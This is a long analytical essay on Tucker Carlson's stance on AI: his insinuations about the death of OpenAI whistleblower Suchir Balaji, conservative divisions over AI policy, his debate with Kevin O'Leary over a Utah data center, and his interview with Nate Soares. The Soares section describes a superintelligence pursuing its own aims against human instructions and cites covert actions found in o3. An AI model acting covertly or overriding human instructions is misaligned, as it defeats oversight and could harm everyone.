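The medical examiner reported no bruises and no injury apart from the gunshot wound, which conflicts with Cohen's finding of a bruise. Only a comparison of the full records could resolve the conflict. Even if Cohen is right, the bruise might have come from a fall. The parents have said that the second autopsy points to homicide, but their lawyer said he would not call it conclusive proof of murder. Ramarao declined to give the San Francisco Examiner a copy, according to Gizmodo's *Tucker Carlson and Sam Altman Get Dark*.

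On January 31, 2025, Balaji's parents sued the city under California's public records law. They alleged that Ramarao told a representative of the medical examiner that her son had publicly accused OpenAI, and that the representative declined to follow up. Their lawyer, Kevin Rooney, told KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, that many facts were inconsistent with the official ruling. The suit sought access to records and did not ask a court to decide how Balaji had died. The city released its findings two weeks later. Rooney called the investigation "far from complete" and asked for more material, including footage from the officers' body cameras. The Week (2025) reproduces a post on X in which Ramarao wrote that the police had given inaccurate information.

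On January 15, 2025, Carlson released an interview with Ramarao whose title called her son the "likely murdered OpenAI whistleblower." Suspicion was easier to defend at that point, because Balaji had accused a powerful company and the city had given his parents very little explanation of his death. The same day, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, called for a full and transparent investigation.

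The parents have since made the campaign their full-time work. Wang (2026), in *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower intensify dispute over suicide ruling*, reports that they hired a former FBI agent and want the medical examiner to change the ruling from suicide to undetermined. This is a more modest request than a finding of homicide, which Ramarao says she still aims to prove. They told Wang that new findings, some about ballistics, had emerged as recently as that May. They have also started a foundation in their son's name and plan to press officials in Washington for stronger whistleblower and witness protections.

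None of this had changed the official conclusion by late May 2026, according to NRI Pulse's *Parents Intensify Fight Over OpenAI Whistleblower Suchir Balaji’s Death* (2026). No authority had publicly linked Balaji's death to his criticism of OpenAI.

### "He was definitely murdered, I think"

In the September 2025 interview, Carlson told Altman that a programmer had accused OpenAI of stealing people's work "and then he wound up murdered." Altman answered that Balaji had killed himself. He called Balaji a friend, though not a close one, and said that the death had badly shaken him and that he had read everything he could about the case, including the whole medical record.

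Carlson said Balaji was "definitely murdered, I think," and listed his reasons. He then told Altman that Balaji's mother claimed her son had been murdered "on your orders." Altman asked whether Carlson believed that. "Well, I'm asking," Carlson replied, and said it was worth looking into. Carlson told Altman three times that he was not accusing him, but Altman said Carlson was, "a little bit."

Carlson told his audience that Balaji had been murdered, and the only possible culprit he mentioned was Altman. He offered no evidence against Altman and never said that Altman had ordered a killing. No public evidence supports Ramarao's allegation against Altman either, and the supposed motive is weak, because Balaji had already published his argument and the Times's lawyers had named other current and former OpenAI employees who might have documents. Killing him would have drawn far more attention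 to his claims, as his death did.

Altman said the case had sounded very suspicious to him at first and that, after the first information came out, he thought it didn't look like a suicide. Carlson took this as support and said, "I'm not being crazy here." Altman said a second report changed his mind because it described the bullet's path and the likely course of events in the room. He did not identify that report, but the medical examiner's report of February 2025 fits the description. Carlson said he had read it too and was left even more confused.

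Altman could have made a better case against murder. He mentioned that Balaji had bought the gun, but not the locked door, the footage or the fob records, which are much harder to reconcile with murder. Instead he said that Balaji's memory and family deserved more respect than he felt in the conversation. Carlson answered that he was asking at the family's request. He also thought that Altman, as a friend, would want to speak to Balaji's mother. Altman said he had offered to, but she had declined.

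### Carlson's claims against the record

Several facts Carlson cited are undisputed. Balaji left no note. He had just been to Catalina Island with friends for his birthday, and his parents say he was happy there. He also spoke to his father by phone, but Carlson's claim that he had "just" done so is misleading, because police found Balaji four days after his parents last heard from him.

These facts don't rule out suicide. Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2025) point out in *Elon Musk escalates feud with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory* that most people who kill themselves leave no note. Carlson asked whether there had ever been a suicide with no indication that the person was suicidal. In 2018 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that more than half of people who died by suicide in 27 states had no known mental health condition. Carlson also asked who orders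 DoorDash and then shoots himself, but a suicidal crisis can come on so fast that a person could order dinner intending to eat it. When Simon and colleagues interviewed people in Houston who had survived nearly fatal attempts, about a quarter said that less than five minutes had passed between the decision and the attempt.

Carlson said there was no evidence at all that Balaji was depressed. India Currents reported that the authorities' letter cited a statement from Ramarao that her son had been under stress after quitting his job. Stress is not the same as depression, and the family rejects parts of the letter, but Carlson left his audience thinking there had been no sign of trouble.

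Carlson's claim that San Francisco "refused to investigate it beyond just calling it a suicide" is false, as Gizmodo noted. Investigators examined the body, the gun, the computer, the footage and the door records. The family complains, more reasonably, that the medical examiner reached a ruling within a day and the city then took eleven weeks to explain it.

Carlson also said that he had called Khanna about the case and that "nothing ever happened." But Khanna had publicly backed the parents, and KTVU's *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower want outside investigation of their son's death* mentions a Silicon Valley congressman's support for their request. Carlson may have meant that no outside inquiry followed. The parents were still asking for further investigation in 2026.

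The "signs of a struggle" are disputed. Investigators saw no disturbance in the apartment and no other injuries, while the family points to the bruise in Cohen's autopsy. Carlson presented the struggle as fact and based his argument on it.

Carlson's claim about the cut camera wires seems to come from a post on X, in which Ramarao shared a photograph that she said showed cut wires in the building's elevator. The photograph cannot show who cut the wires or when. The damage cannot have disabled every camera, since the police had footage to review. The family says some of the footage may be missing or deleted, but outsiders cannot check that without seeing all of it.

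Carlson said blood in more than one room made suicide "impossible," but an injured person can sometimes move before collapsing. Judging whether the blood in Balaji's apartment fits that explanation would require the full scene records. The family's outside expert never visited the apartment, according to Lichtenberg and Roytburg.

Carlson also said there was a wig in the room that did not belong to Balaji. Nobody has publicly established whose it was or how it got there. A guest might have left it weeks earlier, and it is not evidence of an intruder unless something connects it to the night Balaji died.

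### Musk joins in

Hours after the interview came out, Elon Musk posted "He was murdered" on X, where he had more than 200 million followers. Months earlier, he had written that the death did not seem like a suicide. Lichtenberg and Roytburg call the murder theory baseless. That is slightly too strong, because the family has a pathologist's report, but Musk gave no evidence of his own.

Musk also had reasons to want people to think badly of OpenAI, which he had left in 2018. In March 2024 he sued it for allegedly abandoning its mission of building AI for the benefit of humanity. He dropped the suit that June and revived it in August. In August 2025, his companies X and xAI sued OpenAI and Apple, alleging that the two had worked together to harm his AI business.

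Altman told Carlson that he had long considered Musk a hero but now had "different feelings," and that Musk had been trying to slow OpenAI down. Carlson said he had no position on their dispute because he didn't understand it well enough. That was a sensible answer, and a similar one would have been better than what he said about the blood and the wires.

By the spring of 2026 the family's campaign had become tied to Musk's. Balaji's parents attended the Oakland trial of Musk's case against OpenAI, and Ramarao told Wang that they had come to support Musk and draw attention to their son. In June a federal judge dismissed another of Musk's cases, in which xAI accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets by recruiting one of its engineers. The dismissal was with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the case again, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI defeats xAI trade secrets case over recruiting presentation*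 (2026). These cases concern contracts, competition and trade secrets, so a win for Musk in any of them would not show how Balaji died.

### What the press made of it

Gizmodo did the most to check Carlson's claims against the record, and added more about the police findings in an update on September 12. It also described Altman's decision to appear as baffling, given how Carlson talks about technology leaders. Gizmodo wrote that Carlson was either exaggerating the dangers of AI or genuinely afraid of it, and that he had tried to make Altman look cold. Altman comes across in the transcript as more hurt than cold when discussing Balaji.

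One Fortune article focused on Altman's remark that he had not slept well since ChatGPT launched, and presented him as a worried executive rather than a suspect. Another, Lichtenberg and Roytburg's article on Musk, quotes Altman as saying he had not done many interviews in which he was "accused of murder." In The Singju Post's transcript, Carlson interrupts him after "accused of," so the word "murder" was apparently added by a person or by AI. Fortune disclosed that it had used generative AI for the article's first draft and that an editor had verified the article.

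Pirate Wires, which is much closer to the technology industry, thought the argument about ChatGPT's morality mattered more than the argument about whether Balaji was murdered. That is right as far as AI is concerned, because the rules Altman defended affect hundreds of millions of users. But the five minutes on Balaji were potentially more harmful, because they broadcast an unsupported allegation of murder against a living man to a very large audience.

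## Where does Carlson stand in the American right's dispute over AI?

Republicans have argued openly about AI since the summer of 2025, when a proposal to stop states from regulating it for ten years divided the party. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the proposal. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

Carlson belongs with the populist right, conservatives who distrust large technology companies and want AI restrained to protect workers, families or faith. Their main opponents are the tech right, Republican-allied investors, founders and officials who want AI built fast and regulated lightly. Many conservative commentators don't fit neatly into either group.

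### What each side wants

Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist and now host of the *War Room* podcast, has signed more proposals than most on the populist side. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, lists him among the first signers. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

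Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has introduced bills based on similar worries. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing before deployment. That month Hawley also told the National Conservatism Conference, a yearly gathering of nationalist conservatives in Washington, that only humans should drive cars and trucks. Carlson had told Ben Shapiro much the same about trucks seven years earlier. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, told the conference audience that the AI industry shares almost none of their values.

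On the other side, David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI czar, has argued for light regulation as a member of Trump's circle. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder." Six months later, Carlson said people might have to "murder" AI.

The White House has not consistently followed either side. Trump delayed an executive order on testing new models, reportedly after a call from Sacks, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter barriers. Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, asking companies for early access so that the government could check for cybersecurity risks. Ten days later, his administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, describes these events in a survey of right-wing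 hosts' comments on AI.

Several of those hosts mainly defend data centers. Shapiro dismissed worries about water because almonds use far more of it. He is right nationally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, and California's almond orchards use more than fifty times that. But a data center could still strain the water supply of a dry county. Dan Bongino, a podcaster and former FBI deputy director, called the environmental criticism "an op" and said that without American data centers, China would use its own to hack American banks and water plants.

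Matt Walsh, who works for the same company as Shapiro, asked what good it would do to win the race with China if the result was mass unemployment and constant surveillance.

Glenn Beck is harder to place. He signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, also lists him among the signers of a 2026 declaration calling for AI that serves people. Yet in June 2026 he told opponents of data centers that they were wrong, and asked how they would feel about their grandchildren living under an all-powerful Chinese AI. These views are compatible, since a person can want data centers built in America and still want to forbid using them to develop superintelligence. However, fear of Chinese AI is also the usual argument against any ban, so Beck would need to explain why it justifies building data centers but not developing superintelligence.

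Carlson is more hostile to AI than Beck. In May 2026 he complained that nobody had really tried to explain how AI would be good for ordinary people, and said its developers were promising "a slave state run by machines." But he has been much less specific than Bannon or Hawley about what the government should do. Accounts of the main open letters name Bannon, Beck or both, but not Carlson, and he does not appear to have backed any particular AI bill. The closest he has come to a policy is the ban on self-driving trucks he favored in 2018.

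One reason may be that the populists' favorite remedy is hard to reconcile with his fears. Bannon wants the government to inspect powerful models and decide which ones the public may use. Carlson thinks the government is the danger, because AI will help it watch people. He could still support an inspection law that tightly limits what officials may do with their access, but he would have to say what those limits are.

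### The break with Trump

Carlson spoke at a Trump rally in October 2024, but by 2026 the two men were enemies, mainly because of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran that February. Carlson told NPR that he had raised his concerns with Trump shortly before the war and that Trump replied, "We all die anyway." When asked about this, the White House pointed to a post in which Trump called Carlson stupid (DeCamp, 2026, *‘We All Die Anyway’*).

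AI did not cause Carlson's break with Trump, though Carlson has since added surveillance to his complaints about him. In the break, Carlson lost a sympathetic hearing from Trump, who has the most power over federal AI policy. Carlson's planned party might pressure Republicans from outside, but he does not appear to have published an AI platform for it.

### The debate with Kevin O'Leary

Carlson made his fullest argument about data centers in May 2026, when he debated Kevin O'Leary, the Canadian investor known from the TV show *Shark Tank*. O'Leary wanted to build a data center on 40,000 acres in Box Elder County, in northern Utah, an area almost three times the size of Manhattan. The finished site would draw 9 gigawatts, more than all of Utah uses at its peak, according to the Utah newspaper Deseret News.

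In his monologue before the debate, Carlson compared the project with a Boeing factory that he said used a quarter of a gigawatt a year. A gigawatt is already a rate of use, like miles per hour, so adding "a year" is a mistake. He probably had in mind a yearly total of 258 million kilowatt-hours, or about a quarter of a *terawatt-hour*, which averages about 0.03 gigawatts over the year. His mistake weakened his own case, because the data center would use as much power as 36 such factories on his figure but about 300 on the corrected one.

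O'Leary had a partial answer on power. The site would burn natural gas to generate its own electricity, so residents would not necessarily have to compete with it for power from the grid. But its exhaust would add to the pollution in a region that already struggles with air quality, and the site would use whatever water it needed during a severe drought.

Carlson spent much of the debate on subsidies. He asked why Utah's taxpayers should help a private project whose tenants would include some of the richest companies in the world. Under the tax breaks, the developers would get back 80 percent of the real property tax on the computing campus and all of the data center's personal property tax, which covers equipment such as computers. The tax on energy use would fall from 6 percent to 0.5 percent.

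O'Leary replied that states compete for investment and that he could build in Texas or Mississippi instead. "I didn't make those rules up," he said. If he would have gone elsewhere, Utah gave up nothing by offering him a discount, because a fifth of the property tax on a data center is worth more than all of the tax on empty land. But an investor always has reason to say he would go elsewhere. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed the research in 2018 and concluded that incentives probably decide between 2 and 25 percent of the location choices they reward. In the other cases, the state pays for a project it would have gotten anyway. Data centers may be more sensitive to incentives than most businesses, since they can operate far from their customers, but Carlson was right to ask for better proof.

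O'Leary was also right that he did not make the rules. Each state has a reason to outbid its neighbor, even though all of them would collect more revenue if none did. The bidding would continue even if one investor turned down the money. Carlson's complaint therefore applies more to Utah's politicians than to O'Leary, and the remedy would be an agreement among states or a federal limit on such deals.

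The promised revenue deserved more scrutiny than it got. The state agency behind the project said the reduced energy tax would still bring Box Elder County more than $100 million a year once the site was complete. For a 0.5 percent tax to raise that much, the data center would have to spend $20 billion a year on energy. Running at 9 gigawatts around the clock, it would use about 79 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the energy would have to cost about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times what industry in Utah usually pays. Either the estimate includes other revenue or it is much too high.

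O'Leary promised 10,000 construction jobs and 2,000 permanent jobs in the first phase. Carlson thought 2,000 was a poor return. O'Leary then said that the computing done there would lead to millions of jobs elsewhere, but when Carlson asked what they would be, he admitted that nobody knows yet. That answer has some merit, since nobody in 1900 could have listed the jobs that cars would create, from motel clerk to traffic reporter. But unlike cars, AI may be able to do many of the new jobs in addition to the old ones, so past inventions are a weaker guide here than O'Leary assumed. Even if he is right about the total, Box Elder County would be subsidizing jobs that might appear anywhere.

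The two men also disagreed about whether the public had consented. O'Leary said elected officials had approved the project. Carlson answered that taxpayers "had no choice" and that officials had laughed at them when they tried to refuse. He was partly right. The county commissioners, who approved the project unanimously, are elected, but the board of the Military Installation Development Authority, the state agency that also approved it, is not. The public did have some recourse after the decision. Carlson proposed a referendum, and residents had filed for one the week before. If the county attorney allowed it to proceed, they would have 45 days to collect 5,422 signatures.

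Carlson's best and simplest line was "If you take money from taxpayers you should expect them to weigh in." The point holds whether or not AI is dangerous, and O'Leary had no good reply.

### China and the protesters

O'Leary wore a "Utah National Security" cap to the debate. The security case for building large data centers in the United States is reasonable, because AI can now find and exploit weaknesses in software, and China generates more than twice as much electricity as America does. But O'Leary's likely tenants were companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, which would mostly use the site for business. A subsidy meant for national defense should require at least some defense work. Walsh's question also remains, because it would make little sense for people who object to China as a surveillance state to compete with it by building one.

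O'Leary went further and accused named opponents of being foreign operatives. He also said protesters had been bused in from outside the area, but Deseret News noted that he gave no evidence. On Fox Business he claimed that China's government was fueling protests against data centers. Fox later apologized on air and said there was no evidence for this, according to Media Matters. During the debate, Carlson had told O'Leary that he and Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, were dismissing residents' concerns as foreign propaganda, and Fox's apology supported that charge, at least against O'Leary.

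By the summer of 2026, Media Matters was calling the 40,000-acre project "formerly planned," without explaining whether O'Leary had abandoned it or only changed the plan. Carlson cannot take much credit either way, because residents were protesting outside the county commission on May 4, before he debated O'Leary.

### The interview with Nate Soares

On September 11, 2026, Carlson published an interview with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Soares had already made his case to another conservative outlet, in The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now*.

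The timing gave the interview extra weight. Three days earlier Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old employee of Anthropic, had resigned, warning that the company was building something that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed with him and put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10 percent, according to Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*

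Soares told Carlson that the most likely result of building superintelligence is the destruction of the planet. He argued that such systems would pursue their own aims, which would not be quite what people wanted or asked for. He said they would use automated factories to make robots and more data centers until the system could reproduce itself, and would then consume the Earth's resources regardless of human instructions. This account of the conversation comes from *Cómo la superinteligencia podría destruir el planeta* (2026), an article by RT en Español, part of Russia's state broadcaster.

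Soares did not claim to know exactly how people would lose. He compared it to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, one of the best players in history, where it is easy to predict the winner but hard to predict the moves. The comparison helps explain who would win a contest, but it doesn't show that there would be one, because Carlsen has agreed to play against you and an AI might never become an opponent. The argument depends on whether training produces systems with aims that conflict with ours. The covert actions that OpenAI and Apollo Research found in o3 show that this can happen on a small scale, but not that it would happen in every system powerful enough to matter.

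Soares said the machines in his scenario might heat the Earth to hundreds of degrees, because a hotter planet sheds more heat and they would have a lot to get rid of. The physics is correct. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so doubling the Earth's temperature, from about 15°C to about 300°C, would let it shed sixteen times as much heat. Producing that much heat would take roughly 90,000 times as much energy as humanity uses now. Industry that doubled in size every year would reach that level in about 17 years, but it would need a source such as nuclear fusion, because far too little sunlight reaches the Earth. This is a possible end to Soares's scenario, not a reliable prediction, and people would be in serious trouble long before then.

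Soares also answered Carlson's complaint that nobody explains what AI is for. He said many developers hope to make the world much better, starting with a cure for cancer and perhaps later one for aging, and expect a thousand years of technological progress in two years. RT en Español's *Experto explica a Tucker Carlson por qué hay tanto empeño en crear* (2026) reports that revenue from today's models pays for the larger data centers needed to build the next ones. Carlson may still find the developers' promise unbelievable or not worth the risk.

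Carlson and Soares agreed most clearly about power. Carlson said that AI companies are more powerful than the government. Soares agreed "in a sense," saying that they gain this kind of power when people do not understand what they are doing, according to RT en Español's *¿Cuán poderosa es la oligarquía tecnológica de la IA?* (2026). Soares's version is better because Washington had restricted exports of Anthropic's models only three months earlier, which would be hard to do if the company were more powerful than the government.

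To support the point, Soares estimated that in January 2026 only Israel's Mossad and America's National Security Agency could break into nearly anything without the victim clicking a link, and that by March Anthropic's Claude Mythos could too. He said he lacked the security clearance to know the exact figures. His list was probably too short, at least for phones, because Citizen Lab had shown in 2021 that the Israeli company NSO Group could break into iPhones that way.

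Carlson and Soares both fear losing control of AI, but Soares's argument does not depend on AI being conscious, as Carlson has suggested it is, or connected to demons. Soares is also warning about machines that do not exist yet, while Carlson said in 2025 that AI was already beyond human control.

They differ even more over what to do. Soares wants the United States, China and other countries to agree on a worldwide freeze on superintelligence, which he has defended in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. The freeze would leave existing models in use, along with most of the surveillance and job losses that Carlson worries about. To enforce it, governments would have to track advanced chips and inspect data centers, which would give more power to the institutions Carlson trusts least. Yudkowsky has written that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue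 data center by airstrike if a treaty fails. That resembles what Carlson said to Joe Rogan in 2024, except that Yudkowsky meant it as the last step in enforcing an international agreement.

### "Hoax"

Other conservatives attacked such warnings that September. Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Nicastro complained in The American Conservative that the White House and its allies had made beating China their answer to everything. Bannon took the opposite side from Trump and headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington with left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

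Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* and found that attacks on AI safety advocates jumped after Coxon's resignation. Some posts called the advocates a "doomer cult," while others accused them of trying to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. The most active accounts included the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, and people linked to Andreessen's firm. Mike Adams, a broadcaster who calls himself the Health Ranger, also joined in, though he has no known ties to the industry. Johnston sides with the safety advocates and chose accounts that were already promoting the attacks, so the analysis cannot show how many conservatives agreed with the attacks.

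The accusation that warnings about AI are a bid for control deserves to be taken seriously when a company asks for rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. It makes little sense against Soares, who wants to stop Anthropic and OpenAI from building what they most want to build. Carlson himself voiced a similar suspicion in May, four months before he interviewed Soares.

### Has he changed anyone's mind?

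Carlson reaches many people. Columbia Journalism Review noted that one recent episode, on biblical giants, had 1.5 million views on YouTube. But no poll or experiment seems to have measured whether he has changed what Republicans think about AI.

The best evidence that Carlson could persuade his audience about AI comes from his coverage of the coronavirus. In early 2020 he warned his Fox viewers about the virus while Sean Hannity, on the same network, played it down. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that Carlson's viewers changed their behavior earlier than other Fox viewers, and Hannity's changed theirs later. That suggests Carlson's audience will listen to him about an unfamiliar danger. However, he had a nightly television show then, and viewers could respond by washing their hands or staying at home. A listener worried about AI has no equally obvious way to respond.

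Republicans were wary of AI before most of Carlson's warnings. The Pew Research Center found in 2021 that 45 percent of them were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 31 percent of Democrats. By 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 percent. Concern grew much faster among Democrats, few of whom watch Carlson, which suggests that he did not cause the increase. Also in 2025, Gallup found that 79 percent of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development.

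The Future of Life Institute reported even stronger support in a February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters, in which more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI. But the institute campaigns for such oversight, and its survey asked people to choose between pairs of opposing statements, so the wording of the alternatives may have affected the result. The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) presents the poll as support for its principles.

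Polling by Blue Rose Research, which Johnston cites, suggested that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September 2026 than in the previous year. The Soares interview, Coxon's resignation thread, which had 173 million views, and AI executives' calls for a slower pace all came out during the same wave of attention. Carlson may have contributed to the rise, but the polling does not separate his effect from that of the other events.

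Carlson has had no visible success in persuading Trump that AI is dangerous. Trump called the danger a hoax three days after Carlson's interview with Soares came out. Carlson had lobbied Trump about an earlier threat in March 2020, when he drove to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, to urge him to take the coronavirus seriously.
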